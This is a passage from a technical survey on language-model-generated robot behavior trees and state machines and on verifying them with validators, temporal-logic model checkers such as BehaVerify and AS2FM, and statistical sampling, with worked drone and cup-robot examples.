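Most of the other responses were valid trees for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, when asked to call the elevator, the agent wrote a tree that has the robot drive to the elevator and wait. One tree from Gemma referred to a television and rooms that were not on the list of known names. In simulation and on the physical robot, both models responded to a request to find out a person's name as if somebody were chatting with them.

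A substitute plan can mislead a user more than an error message, because the robot sets off and appears to carry out the request. Salfity and colleagues suggest adding a check that the tree matches the user's intention. They also propose, but did not test, having the agent summarize the tree in plain language before the robot runs it.

### Whether state machines are easier to write

Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues argue in *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* that language models handle state machines better than behavior trees. To write a tree, a model has to understand how ticks and statuses travel through it. The researchers consider states and explicit transitions closer to ordinary language.

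They compared their system, Fabric, with the older BTGenBot on five navigation tasks, which had one or four destinations and up to four alternatives for unreachable ones. Each model wrote ten plans per task, and three people judged the plans with the help of a simulation. The table shows how many of each model's 50 plans were fully correct.

| Model | State machine, no example | Tree, no example | State machine, one example | Tree, one example |
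|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 0 | 46 (of 49) | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 13 | 50 | 50 |

Over all these plans, 90 percent of the state machines and 54 percent of the trees were correct. Ratnayake and colleagues write that state machines did better both with and without an example, but in their own results trees did better with one example, with all 150 correct compared with 145 of 149 state machines.

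Differences between the prompts may explain the gap in results without an example better than differences between the formats do. The example in BTGenBot's prompt includes every action at least once so that the model can see the names and types of the parameters. Without the example, a model may have to guess them. Fabric's prompt describes the robot's capabilities separately. Ratnayake and colleagues suggest that the missing example caused the failures, and they credit their own way of building the prompt.

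Other results show that models can write trees without an example if they know which actions exist. In the benchmark for BTGenBot-2, which this comparison didn't include, GPT-5 Thinking solved 32 of the 36 easy and medium tasks this way. In the contract study, without templates, 98 percent of Sonnet's first trees were valid.

The two formats are also more alike than their names suggest. A model that writes a plan for Fabric doesn't list states and transitions. It writes nested XML with four kinds of block:

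- "Sequential" runs steps in order, like a sequence.
- "Recovery" tries alternatives after a failure, like a fallback.
- "Parallel Any" runs several steps at once and continues when one has finished.
- "Parallel All" does the same but waits for all of them.

Fabric then turns the blocks into a state machine. No block is a jump back to an earlier step, so the experiment compares two tree-like notations with different prompts. It does not show whether a model writes explicit transitions more reliably than a tree.

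Small models running on a local computer instead did slightly better with trees, getting 13 percent of them correct compared with 10 percent of state machines. When Fabric's prompt contained an example, these models either copied it or failed, possibly because the prompt was too long for them. Ratnayake and colleagues also ran three tasks on a physical robot, including one where the robot asks for a person's name and reports back, but they present these as demonstrations and give no success rates.

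### What a validator catches

A validator compares each part of a plan with a list of what is allowed. It doesn't compare the plan with the request.

| Fault | Does a validator catch it? |
|---|---|
| Explanatory text instead of a tree | Yes |
| Broken XML or a missing root | Yes |
| A skill or node that doesn't exist | Yes |
| A missing parameter, or one of the wrong type | Yes |
| A sequence where the task needs a fallback | No |
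| A wrong memory setting | No |
| Picking up an object while holding another | No |
| Correct steps in the wrong order | No |
| A working plan for a different task | No |

In the contract study, 87 of 440 simulated trials failed. In 14 of these, about one in six, the agent never produced a tree that passed the validator, so the robot didn't move. In 56, the tree passed but then ended in an error or ran out of time, for example because the robot tried to grasp an object while its gripper was already full. In the remaining 17, the tree passed and ran to its end without achieving the goal.

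In simulation, the validator rejected 26 first attempts, and retries with error messages repaired 12 of them. Gemma repaired 8 of its 13 invalid trees without templates, but only 2 of 11 with them. Salfity and colleagues suspect that the extra material sometimes overwhelms the smaller model.

A model can write valid trees and still make decisions no better than chance. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) uses an invented physics in which the color, shape and position of objects determine the order in which a robot arm may safely move them. A model cannot know these rules unless it is given them or trained on them. Without the rules, GPT-4.1 wrote trees that passed the format check 96.3 percent of the time but put only 48 percent of object pairs in the right order. Invalid trees scored zero, so the valid ones alone did about as well as chance. When a search system supplied the relevant rules,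 the score rose to 61 percent. The best small models, trained first on the rules and then on writing trees, reached 85 percent.

Adding information to the prompt can make the output worse. One of these small models wrote only valid trees until Sathi and Tiwari added a long extract from the rules. It then wrote an analysis of the scene, and none of its output was valid. Splitting the work into two calls solved the problem. In the first call, the model read a short extract and listed the objects in order, and in the second it turned the list into a tree.

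A program can also prevent invalid output by restricting the model at each point to words that fit the grammar. In the same study, this produced trees that compiled but did the wrong thing, because the grammar pushed the model away from the plan it would otherwise have written. Forcing only the opening tag worked better. This kept the model from starting with an explanation but did not constrain the rest of the tree.

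Running a tree in a simulator reveals some faults that a validator misses. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) describes tests of generated nodes for a four-legged robot in 20 simulated mazes. Only one of the nodes that had passed a validity check raised the rate at which the robot reached its goal, from 50 to 60 percent, and it also increased collisions from 0.40 to 1.70.

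Such tests can fail in a game without harming anybody. In *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write trees for characters in shooter games on a Tencent platform. After each round, the model received game statistics and a second model's analysis of the recorded movements, and revised the trees. In two runs, the trees came close to the best possible score for the chosen measure, time between kills. This method works when a number measures what the designer wants, but it shows only how a tree behaves in the situations that came up.

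### What stronger models change

All the models in these comparisons have stronger successors, so the failure rates would probably be lower today. Bad syntax and invented names are rare with capable models. Adami and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write 10,000 trees from images of simulated tabletops, with a fixed format and one example in the prompt. A checking program found two faults, a misspelled object name and a wrong object number. The researchers also inspected a sample by hand and found no systematic errors in the logic.

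Better models also make fewer mistakes that a validator misses. In the contract study without templates, Gemma wrote 50 trees that passed the validator and then failed, and Sonnet wrote 9. On the physical robot, Sonnet wrote working trees for nearly all the possible requests, but it was no better than Gemma at declining impossible ones. A stronger model would still need to be given the rules of an invented world or a particular factory.

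## Proving properties of a plan by model checking

A validator would accept a search tree in which "Find cup" is a sequence instead of a fallback, because every node in it is legal. A model checker can reject that tree, but only if someone has specified what the tree should achieve and how the robot's surroundings can change. Serbinowska and colleagues built BehaVerify to model-check behavior trees. The user writes one text file containing the tree, its variables, its environment and the properties to check. BehaVerify translates the file into a model for nuXmv, an existing model checker, which confirms a property or returns a counterexample.

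### Writing the model

The "drunken drone" is small enough to show every step. Its file begins with the variables counted earlier. The blackboard holds the direction and the request for a new goal, here called *new*, and the environment holds the positions of the drone and its goal. Columns and rows are numbered from 0 to 19. Leaves can change the blackboard during a tick, but the environment changes only between ticks.

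The file also describes the three leaves.

| Leaf | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At goal? | Compares the positions of drone and goal | Success if they are equal, otherwise failure |
| Request new goal | Sets *new* to yes and the direction to none | Running |
| Choose direction | Sets *new* to no and the direction to north, south, east or west | Success |

The environment updates take the place of the physical world. After each tick, nuXmv applies these rules:

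- If *new* is yes, the goal moves to any square on the grid. Otherwise it stays where it is.
- If the direction is west, the drone's column *x* becomes max(0, *x* − 1). If it is east, *x* becomes min(19, *x* + 1).
- South and north change the row in the same way.

The checker explores every value the file allows, so a drone away from its goal has four possible next moves, and a request for a new goal has 400 possible results.

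In one possible run, the drone and its goal both start in column 0, row 0, so "At goal?" succeeds at the first tick and "Request new goal" runs. The goal then changes to column 2, row 3. At the second tick, "At goal?" fails, and the drone chooses north and moves to row 1.

### Stating properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and a plan has an LTL property if all its runs do. In BehaVerify, each time step is one tick.

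| Formula | Meaning | Example for the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later tick | G (not *battery empty*) |
| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later tick | F *cup delivered* |
| X *p* | *p* is true at the next tick | X *holding cup* |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every tick until then | (not *driving*) U *door open* |

The letters G, F, X and U stand for "globally", "finally", "next" and "until". Most useful properties combine them. For example, G (*battery low* → F *charging*) means that whenever the battery is low, the robot charges then or later.

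Computation tree logic (CTL) also accounts for the different ways a run can continue. It puts A ("in every possible future") or E ("in at least one") before each operator. AG *p* means that *p* is true in every state the plan can reach. Such a property, called an invariant, is the simplest kind to check.

### "Always arrives" and "can still arrive"

Two CTL formulas about the drone look almost the same:

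- AG AF *at goal*: from every reachable state, every future leads to the goal.
- AG EF *at goal*: from every reachable state, at least one future leads to the goal.

(The AG at the front matters because the drone starts at its goal, so AF *at goal* alone would be true before the first tick.)

The first formula is false and the second is true. A checker can establish both by working backwards from the goal. For the second formula, it starts with the set of states where the drone is at its goal. It then adds every state from which at least one choice leads into the set. These are the states where the drone is one square away. The next round adds the states two squares away, and so on. The farthest square is 38 moves from the goal, so after 38 rounds the set contains every reachable state.

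For the first formula, the checker can add a state to the set only if all of that state's choices lead into the set. A drone next to its goal has four choices, and only one leads to the goal. No state qualifies, so the set never grows and the formula fails as soon as a new goal appears on another square.

nuXmv stores such sets in a compressed form called binary decision diagrams, so it doesn't have to go through the states one at a time.

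One counterexample to the first formula is the drone's endless flight north and south. A shorter loop is a drone in column 0 that keeps choosing west, since the update rules leave it in place. BehaVerify can draw a counterexample as one picture per tick, with each node colored by its status and each leaf labeled with the values it wrote. For grids like this one, it can also draw the drone's path.

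If the drone chose its directions with fixed probabilities, the chance of such an endless loop would be zero. The checker still reports the loop because it tests only whether a behavior is possible, regardless of its probability. This test is too strict for a drone that chooses at random, but it is appropriate if the choices represent wind or a person who might get in the way every time.

The weaker formula, AG EF *cup delivered*, is still useful because it rules out dead ends. If it holds, the robot can never reach a state from which delivering the cup is impossible. LTL has no equivalent formula, because an LTL formula applies to each run separately, and whether the robot can still deliver the cup also depends on the other ways the run could have continued.

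### A whole tick as one transition

The simplest translation of a tree gives the checker one transition for each node visit and one for the environment, so the two ticks described above would take 15 transitions. BehaVerify uses an encoding called fastforwarding, which computes the result of a whole tick in advance, so the same two ticks take two transitions.

A variable may change more than once during a tick, so the encoding gives each possible change a numbered stage. Stage 0 is the value at the start of the tick. For the entry *new*, "Request new goal" is the first leaf that could change it and "Choose direction" is the second:

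*new₁* = yes, if "At goal?" succeeds; otherwise *new₀*

*new₂* = no, if "At goal?" fails; otherwise *new₁*

At the end of the tick, *new* is therefore yes if the drone was at its goal and no otherwise. The checker needs no memory for these stages because it can calculate them from the state at the start. The drone's choice among four directions cannot be calculated from that state, so it gets its own variable. Compilers and checkers for C programs use the same technique.

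Serbinowska and colleagues explain why this compression loses nothing. Each node runs at most once per tick, in an order fixed by the tree, and the environment doesn't change during the tick. The result of a tick therefore depends only on the values at its start and the choices its leaves make. Their theory already defines a tree's behavior in whole ticks, and the compressed model is bisimilar to that definition. This means that every step in one has a counterpart in the other with the same values, and the same holds from the resulting states. Bisimilar models satisfy exactly the same LTL and CTL formulas. The compressed model also preserves the "can still" properties, because a choice inside a tick becomes a branch of the single transition. A property can refer to the middle of a tick by naming a stage.

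The argument assumes that leaves return immediately and that nothing outside the tree changes during a tick. Neither encoding represents an event such as someone taking the cup between two nodes of the same tick.

To measure the gain, Serbinowska and colleagues ran both encodings in BehaVerify on a test tree of increasing size. The times are in seconds, with a limit of five minutes per check.

| Nodes | CTL, whole tick | CTL, node by node | LTL, whole tick | LTL, node by node |
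|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | Over 300 |
| 519 | 0.24 | Over 300 | 13.62 | Over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | Over 300 | 153.65 | Over 300 |

Whenever checking finished for both encodings, they gave the same answer. At 263 nodes, the node-by-node model has about 74,000 reachable states and the compressed model about 765. Counting every combination of variable values, reachable or not, gives about 2²²⁷ states for the node-by-node model and 2¹⁰ for the compressed model. The node-by-node model has to store which node is active and the status of every leaf, so each additional leaf multiplies the number of combinations.

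The test tree has only a counter and one yes-or-no entry on its blackboard, so a tree of the same size with many variables could take much longer to check.

### A critical battery that the tree overlooks

Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, presents a tree for a drone that searches an area with its camera. The drone's battery is good, low or critical. At "low" the drone should fly to its charging station, and at "critical" it should land at once. This part of the tree handles the battery:

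```
Reactive sequence: Main
├── Sequence with memory: Battery
│   ├── Fallback with memory: Emergency
│   │   ├── Action: Measure battery
│   │   ├── Condition: Battery not critical?
│   │   └── Action: Land
│   ├── Condition: Battery not critical?
│   └── Fallback with memory: Recharge
│       ├── Condition: Battery good?
│       └── Action: Fly to charging station
├── Fallback with memory: Check position
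│   └── ...
└── Sequence with memory: Mission
    └── ...
```

(Decorators, left out here, turn the results of "Measure battery" and "Land" into failures. After a measurement, "Emergency" therefore always goes on to the condition, and after an emergency landing the whole mission fails.)

Ingrand used his tool, BT2Fiacre, to prove that the drone always attempts to land when its battery is critical. The formula has the form G (*p* → F *q*), where *p* means that "Measure battery" has just finished and the battery is critical, and *q* means that "Land" gets a tick. He also proved that the drone attempts to land within two ticks.

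Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree as closely as they could in BehaVerify and checked a stricter property:

G (*Main active* → (*battery critical* → *Land active*))

In other words, "Land" must run in every tick in which "Main" runs and the battery is critical. This property is false, and the counterexample works as follows:

1. The battery is low. Both copies of "Battery not critical?" succeed, "Battery good?" fails, and the drone sets off for its charging station. "Fly to charging station" returns running.
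2. Before the next tick, the battery drops to critical.
3. "Main" starts again from its first child, "Battery". But "Battery" is a memory node, so it resumes at "Recharge", which resumes at "Fly to charging station". "Measure battery", both copies of the critical-battery condition, and "Land" get no tick.

The drone keeps flying towards the station with a critical battery because its response to the earlier warning prevents it from detecting the later one. The memory one level below "Main" makes the battery check useless as a guard during the flight. A reviewer could easily miss this, because "Main" is reactive and the check is its first child, which looks like the standard safety guard.

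Both proofs are correct. Ingrand's formula applies only immediately after a measurement, and the tree takes no measurements on the way to the station. Serbinowska and colleagues point out that Ingrand could have stated the stricter property in his own tool. They credit their discovery to fast checks that used little computation, which let them try more properties.

After this tree was rewritten in a more reactive style to reduce its reachable states, proving that the drone never exceeds its maximum height took half a second instead of 87 seconds.

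### What other checkers can state

Several other tools check behavior trees exhaustively. The table follows the comparison by Serbinowska and colleagues, who developed BehaVerify.

| Tool | Kinds of property | Can properties mention variables? | Truly parallel nodes | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaVerify | Invariants, LTL, CTL | Yes | No | With a tick counter on the blackboard |
| BT2Fiacre | Invariants, LTL, CTL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
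| BT2BIP | Invariants, LTL | Yes | Yes | No |
| MoVe4BT | LTL | No | Yes | Yes |

A fifth tool, ArcadeBT, proves only safety properties. MoVe4BT could not express the battery property directly because the formula includes the battery level. BT2Fiacre suits plans with real deadlines because its models include time. Matheu (2025) also handles timing by translating behavior trees into timed automata (state machines with clocks) and checking them with the tool Uppaal.

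The tools differ in their input formats and in what their nodes mean, so nobody can simply run all of them on the same files. Serbinowska and colleagues instead compared them on each tool's own published examples. Their 2024 paper found that BehaVerify scaled significantly better than MoVe4BT with both tree size and the number of states. They later put this advantage at about two orders of magnitude. In their 2026 tests, MoVe4BT stopped with an error on the largest tree, which had 2,055 nodes. BT2BIP ran out of time on LTL properties of its larger trees, but they couldn't repeat that result because its published software didn't run on their systems.

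They describe BehaVerify as several orders of magnitude faster than BT2Fiacre, which failed to check the drone's maximum height within five minutes. Ingrand had allowed his tool far more time and memory. On a server with 256 GB, it took 76 minutes to list the tree's 49 million states and another four minutes to check the height. BehaVerify took 87 seconds on the closest copy of that tree, which makes it about 55 times faster, though the computers were different and the models differed slightly. The states also have to be listed only once, and Ingrand's tool then checked the battery property in a thousandth of a second.

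BT2Fiacre can handle trees from real projects, but it can be slow. Listing the 172 million states of a Nav2 navigation tree took about 96 minutes. Ingrand also checked how individual node types behave. Nav2's "Recovery" node has two children, and the second, the recovery action, runs only after the first has failed. He proved, for example, that if the recovery action fails, the whole node fails.

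Independent tools sometimes find the same faults. BT2BIP, BT2Fiacre and BehaVerify all find that a Mars rover can be unprotected when a storm hits, in one case because its response to low power takes priority over hibernation. All three also find the same fault in a train controller that is supposed to keep the train from moving with a door open.

### Where the properties come from

A program can generate some properties from the tree alone. For every node, BT2Fiacre tries to prove separately that the node cannot succeed, cannot fail and cannot be interrupted. A counterexample shows that the outcome is possible, which is usually the desired result. These checks reveal branches that can never run. They also help identify properties that are true only because their condition never occurs. For example, "if the battery is critical, the drone lands" is true of any model in which the battery never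 becomes critical, so a reviewer should confirm that the condition in such a property can occur.

When one plan replaces another, the old plan can serve as the specification for the new one. *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to convert behavior trees into state machines and vice versa. It then uses NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, to check that the new plan can do everything the old one could, does nothing else, never gets stuck and ends with the same result.

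The tests of tree conversion used GPT-4o and two Chinese reasoning models. When the prompt included step-by-step conversion rules, 91 to 98 percent of the state machines passed at the first attempt, compared with only 29 to 33 percent without the rules. In one example without the rules, the machine lacked some of the tree's paths and had transitions that didn't belong. Two older converters that use fixed rules and no language model got every case right. The argument for using a language model is that it accepts plans in more formats and produces smaller machines.

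People have to write most other properties. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, wrote 15 driving rules for a small wheeled robot and had GPT-4o write the robot's plans as state machines for NuSMV to check. After each round, another language model used the share of broken rules to revise the prompt. After ten rounds, plans for new tasks satisfied 86 percent of the rules on average, or 95 percent if the prompt also contained worked examples. Fine-tuning the model reached 98 percent.

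One of the rules shows how easily a formula can say less than its author intends. It is meant to make the robot stop when it sees a pedestrian:

G (*pedestrian* → F *stop*)

F ("eventually") allows any delay, so a robot that hits the pedestrian and stops a minute later obeys the rule. With X ("next") instead of F, the robot would have to stop at the next step. If a model improves its plans using scores on such rules, its score does not rise when a plan does better than the formula requires.

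A score also gives a language model little information about what to change. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compared two kinds of feedback on wrong answers about software requirements. Both groups of models started at 46.2 percent, but those that received the violated requirement and a concrete counterexample did 18.5 percentage points better than those that received only the requirement. For a behavior tree, the corresponding feedback would be a tick-by-tick record of the run.

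### When language models write both the plan and the property

Farmers and most other users can't write temporal logic. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, therefore had language models write both the plan and the property for farm robots. Their system works in five steps:

1. One model turns the farmer's request into a mission file with the structure of a behavior tree.
2. A second model, which doesn't see that file, turns the same request into an LTL formula.
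3. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula.
4. A third model, from a different company, judges whether these runs match the request. If they don't, the second model writes a new formula.
5. The model checker SPIN tests the mission against the formula. If it finds a violation, the first model writes a new mission.

One request was to measure the temperature at the northernmost tree, then take a CO₂ reading if the result was below 30°C and a thermal picture otherwise. The second model wrote, in slightly simplified form:

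*go to tree* ∧ X (*measure* ∧ X ((*below 30* ∧ X *CO₂ reading*) ∨ (*30 or more* ∧ X *picture*)))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

The first two models, both copies of Claude Sonnet 4, work separately so that one model's misreading doesn't spread to the other. They compare only the number of tasks they found in the request. Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried letting them share more, but even trivial details biased the results. The arrangement helps with ambiguous requests such as "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which has at least three possible meanings. The third model, GPT-5, rejected the first formula for that request, and the second model then corrected its interpretation.

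They tested 14 missions five times each.

| Type of request | Successful attempts | Conflicts found | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Vague wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

An attempt counted as successful if the models agreed, SPIN confirmed the mission and the result matched the user's intention. The farmers' requests had no conditions or branches, so they tested the checker less than the laboratory missions did.

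Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, also use a language model to translate the plan from ordinary language into the model that the checker uses to judge whether the plan is valid. With GPT-5, the method reached an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed errors, of 96.3 percent on a simplified set of test plans. A mistake in the translation could make the checker prove something about a different plan. Zuzuárregui and Carpin avoid this risk by translating the mission file with an ordinary program.

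Their method can still approve a dangerous mission if nobody states the rule it breaks. One farmer asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row, a rough estimate of the field's length. The field measured about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave the field. The models had these measurements, but neither the request nor the formula required the robot to stay inside it. In the published results, a mission with a 300-foot row counts as a success in all five attempts.

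The type of formula Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose makes this omission more likely. They use co-safe LTL, a restricted form in which a finite run is enough to show that a property is true. It suits missions that end, but it leaves out G, so the second model could not have written G (*inside field*). They conclude that some constraints should apply to every mission, whatever the user asks for. Checking that the robot stays inside the field would also require its position as a variable, and their example formula mentions only actions and a temperature reading.

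## Checking the leaf code, the robot and its surroundings

A proof that the farm robot stays inside its field would apply only to the text file given to the model checker. That file contains the tree and a description of its leaves and the robot's surroundings, and people write most of that description by hand. BehaVerify models the standard control-flow nodes and many common leaves automatically, but users have to describe their own custom leaves, as Serbinowska and colleagues explain. If any part of the description is wrong, the robot can break a property that the checker has correctly proved.

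| Part of the model | Assumption | How the cup robot could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf code | "Grasp cup" succeeds only if the gripper holds the cup | The code returns success as soon as the gripper has closed |
| Node types | "Fetch" starts again from its first child at every tick | The library's sequence resumes at the running child |
| Timing | Every leaf returns immediately | "At cup?" waits two seconds for a camera image |
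| Communication | An order to stop takes effect at once | The order arrives after the robot has hit a table |
| Movement | The robot is in one square, then in the next | It clips a chair between the two |
| Surroundings | The battery loses at most 1 percent per tick | An old battery drops from 22 to 15 percent in one tick |

Generating the robot's program from the file the checker reads removes some of these differences. BehaVerify can turn its file into Python code for PyTrees, and Serbinowska and colleagues have run such trees on underwater vehicles and drones. In the generated program, the user replaces the environment's rule for moving the drone by one square with functions that read real sensors and send real commands, and the proof doesn't cover those functions.

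### Logic hidden in leaf code

A reviewer learns little from a readable tree if most of the decisions are in the leaf code. Suppose the code for "Deliver cup" contains a rule to put the cup on the nearest table if the user is more than ten metres away. The tree looks the same with or without this rule, and a model based on the tree omits it.

Coding agents tend to write leaves like this. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) had Claude Code program a humanoid robot called Pepper. The agent wrote both the script, in a language called Playful whose rules form a behavior tree, and the Python code beneath it. It programmed a "greeter" that waves at people and approaches them, and a "guardian" that patrols a location and politely keeps people away from it. The researchers then counted the pieces of behavior logic in the script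 and in the Python code.

| Kind of logic | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Script: conditions that activate a behavior | 16 | 20 |
| Script: priorities | 20 | 56 |
| Script: changes of mode | 4 | 0 |
| Script: total | 40 | 76 |
| Python: conditions | 24 | 11 |
| Python: reading and writing memory | 17 | 8 |
| Python: total | 41 | 19 |

An expert wrote the guidelines after seeing the agent's earlier attempts. They require the script to include safety constraints and to describe the behavior completely, so that nobody has to read the Python code to understand it.

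The guidelines raised the ratio of script logic to Python logic from about 1 to 4. This change overstates the improvement, because the script's entire net increase came from additional priorities. The drop in Python logic from 41 pieces to 19 matters more to a reviewer, though 11 conditions stayed in Python even with the guidelines. The comparison covers only two simple behaviors, one robot and one language model.

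Both versions worked, so a demonstration would not have revealed the difference, but a reviewer would have more new code to read in the version written without guidelines. With guidelines, the guardian reused 61 percent of its Python code from the greeter and needed 144 new lines, compared with 15 percent and 263 new lines without them.

A tree can be checked even if its leaves contain some hidden logic, as long as the model lets a leaf return any status at any tick. A safety property proved this way holds whatever status the real code returns, provided the code has no other effects that the model leaves out. However, some counterexamples will be impossible in practice, and most liveness properties will fail because a leaf in the model can return "running" forever and never finish its task.

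### Neural networks as leaves

A reviewer can't read the logic of a neural network, but a program can list its complete behavior in a table if it has few enough possible inputs. Serbinowska and colleagues did this for a network that replaced the usual path-finding algorithm of a drone on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network takes the positions of the drone and its goal, 10,000 combinations in all, and outputs one of four directions or "no move". BehaVerify ran the network on every combination and gave the resulting table to the model checker. The check is therefore exact for that network, and the amount of computation it needs depends on the number of input combinations rather than the number of neurons.

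They trained two networks. One made no mistakes on its training data, and the other was right 99.95 percent of the time. The checker proved that neither network ever steers the drone into an obstacle. However, only the first network always brings the drone to every goal that isn't inside an obstacle. With the second, the drone can stop short of its goal and stay there forever.

A single wrong answer can cause this. If the network outputs "no move" in some position, its input is the same at the next tick, so it outputs "no move" again. A test of the network alone would count this as one error among thousands of correct answers. Finding the permanent failure requires checking the network together with the tree and the environment.

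Tables also have limits. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, used a table with 6.25 million inputs for a larger grid. They proved in under 30 seconds that the drone never hits an obstacle, but gave up after an hour of trying to prove that it reaches its goals. A camera image has far too many possible values for a table. The alternative is to reproduce the network's arithmetic inside the checker. On a small grid, this took about 153 seconds for a network with 300 neurons, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the table.

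Some guarantees don't require checking the network at all. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, place a learned controller behind two others:

```
Reactive sequence (root)
├── Fallback: Stay safe
│   ├── Condition: Safe?
│   └── Action: Emergency controller
├── Fallback: Finish in time
│   ├── Condition: Time left?
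│   └── Action: Conventional controller
└── Action: Learned controller
```

The learned controller runs only while the robot is safe and has time left. When the time is up, a conventional controller finishes the task. Sprague and Ögren prove that the robot stays safe and reaches its goal in finite time if three conditions hold:

- The emergency controller works as a safety guard that allows for the largest movement another controller can make in one step.
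- The conventional controller reaches the goal from wherever the emergency controller hands over, and does not trigger the emergency controller again.
- The learned controller has the same goal and a fixed time limit, τ.

The learned controller then adds at most τ to the guaranteed time.

The second condition is hard to meet if the emergency controller starts and stops at the same boundary, because the controllers may push the robot back and forth across it. A second theorem therefore uses two boundaries. The emergency controller starts when the robot leaves a large region and hands over control only when the robot is well inside a smaller one. The cup robot's *charging* entry prevents this chattering in the same way.

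Sprague and Ögren tested the design in a simulation of a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They measured effort as the total force applied over time.

| Controller | Time in seconds | Effort in newton-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10.2 | 3.70 |
| Learned controller alone | 10.3 | 3.73 |
| Conventional controller alone | 20.2 | 8.40 |
| Tree with all three controllers | 14.8 | 4.48 |

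The tree needed about 20 percent more effort than the network alone, but only about half the effort of the conventional controller. The method requires a conventional controller that provably completes the task. If a team trained a network because it had no such controller, the emergency branch can still keep the robot safe, but the robot is not guaranteed to finish the task.

### One name, two kinds of sequence

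A tree can also behave differently from its model if the library that runs it uses different rules for its nodes than the model does. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, a sequence in PyTrees corresponds to a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, and BehaviorTree.CPP's sequence with memory has no direct counterpart in PyTrees. So if "Fetch" is a plain sequence, the cup robot keeps checking its battery on the way to the cup when the tree runs in PyTrees, but not when it runs in BehaviorTree.CPP.

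BehaVerify follows the rules of PyTrees because its developers run their trees with that library. A BehaVerify proof that the cup robot always turns back on a low battery would not apply to a BehaviorTree.CPP file with the same node names. To catch differences in behavior within their own software, the developers also generate a Haskell version of each tree and compare it with the Python program and the checker's model. BehaVerify can't generate code for BehaviorTree.CPP yet, so a team that uses that library has to translate its tree carefully or choose a checker that reads its files.

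### Sampling runs of the whole system

*AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents one such checker. It reads the XML file of a BehaviorTree.CPP tree directly and comes with models of the standard nodes. The user supplies state machines describing the leaves, the environment and the ROS 2 programs that carry out the robot's skills.

AS2FM also models the messages between these programs. Each kind of message has its own small state machine, which records whether a message is waiting. A leaf can therefore send an order and continue before the receiving program has handled it. A shared clock controls the timers, so parts of the system can run at different rates.

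Such a model often has too many states for an exhaustive check. Henkel and colleagues therefore use statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs and counts how many satisfy the property. The number of runs depends on the required precision. By a standard bound,

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs are enough to estimate a probability with an error of at most ε, except for a chance δ that the error is larger. Henkel and colleagues chose a maximum error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 percent, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. Some tools use other rules and need a different number. The formula doesn't contain the number of states, which is why the method can handle large models.

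The AS2FM case study is an assembly robot that moves a block and may drop it. The model consists of 14 state machines. The property being checked requires the robot either to complete the move or to start recovering the block within a set time after the move is aborted. A statistical model checker run on AS2FM's output estimated that the property holds with probability 0.499.

The recorded runs showed the cause. The tree used a plain `Sequence`, so it checked for a fallen block only before the move began. In the model, the robot drops the block half the time, and in those runs the robot never started the recovery. After Henkel and colleagues replaced the node with a `ReactiveSequence`, the estimate rose to 1. Each check took less than a second.

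An estimate of 1 does not prove that the property always holds because, as Henkel and colleagues acknowledge, sampling can miss rare cases. A fault that occurs in one out of 100,000 runs has an 83 percent chance of not appearing in 18,445 runs. A robot that moves a thousand blocks a day would encounter it about once every hundred days.

The result also depends on the probabilities the designer enters. The estimate of 0.499 reflects the assumption that half of all blocks fall. If the designer had entered one in a million instead, the faulty tree would almost certainly have scored 1 as well. An exhaustive checker, which ignores probabilities, would still find the fault.

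The 2026 version of BehaVerify keeps environment variables separate from the blackboard. Henkel and colleagues criticise BehaVerify for having no explicit model of the environment because it describes the environment on the blackboard, but this is not true of the 2026 version. The theory behind the 2024 version, which they cite, also had inputs from an environment, as Serbinowska and colleagues explain in their paper on neural networks.

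Their other criticism, that BehaVerify can't describe a larger robot system, is still largely correct. BehaVerify has no built-in ROS messages, truly parallel nodes or durations for individual nodes. A user could represent a delayed message with an extra variable, but would have to work out the rules for it by hand.

On a grid task, AS2FM was slower than BehaVerify for grids up to about 110 squares wide and faster for larger ones. AS2FM produces an estimate, whereas BehaVerify produces a proof, so the choice also depends on how rare a fault the user needs to rule out.

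### Movement between two squares

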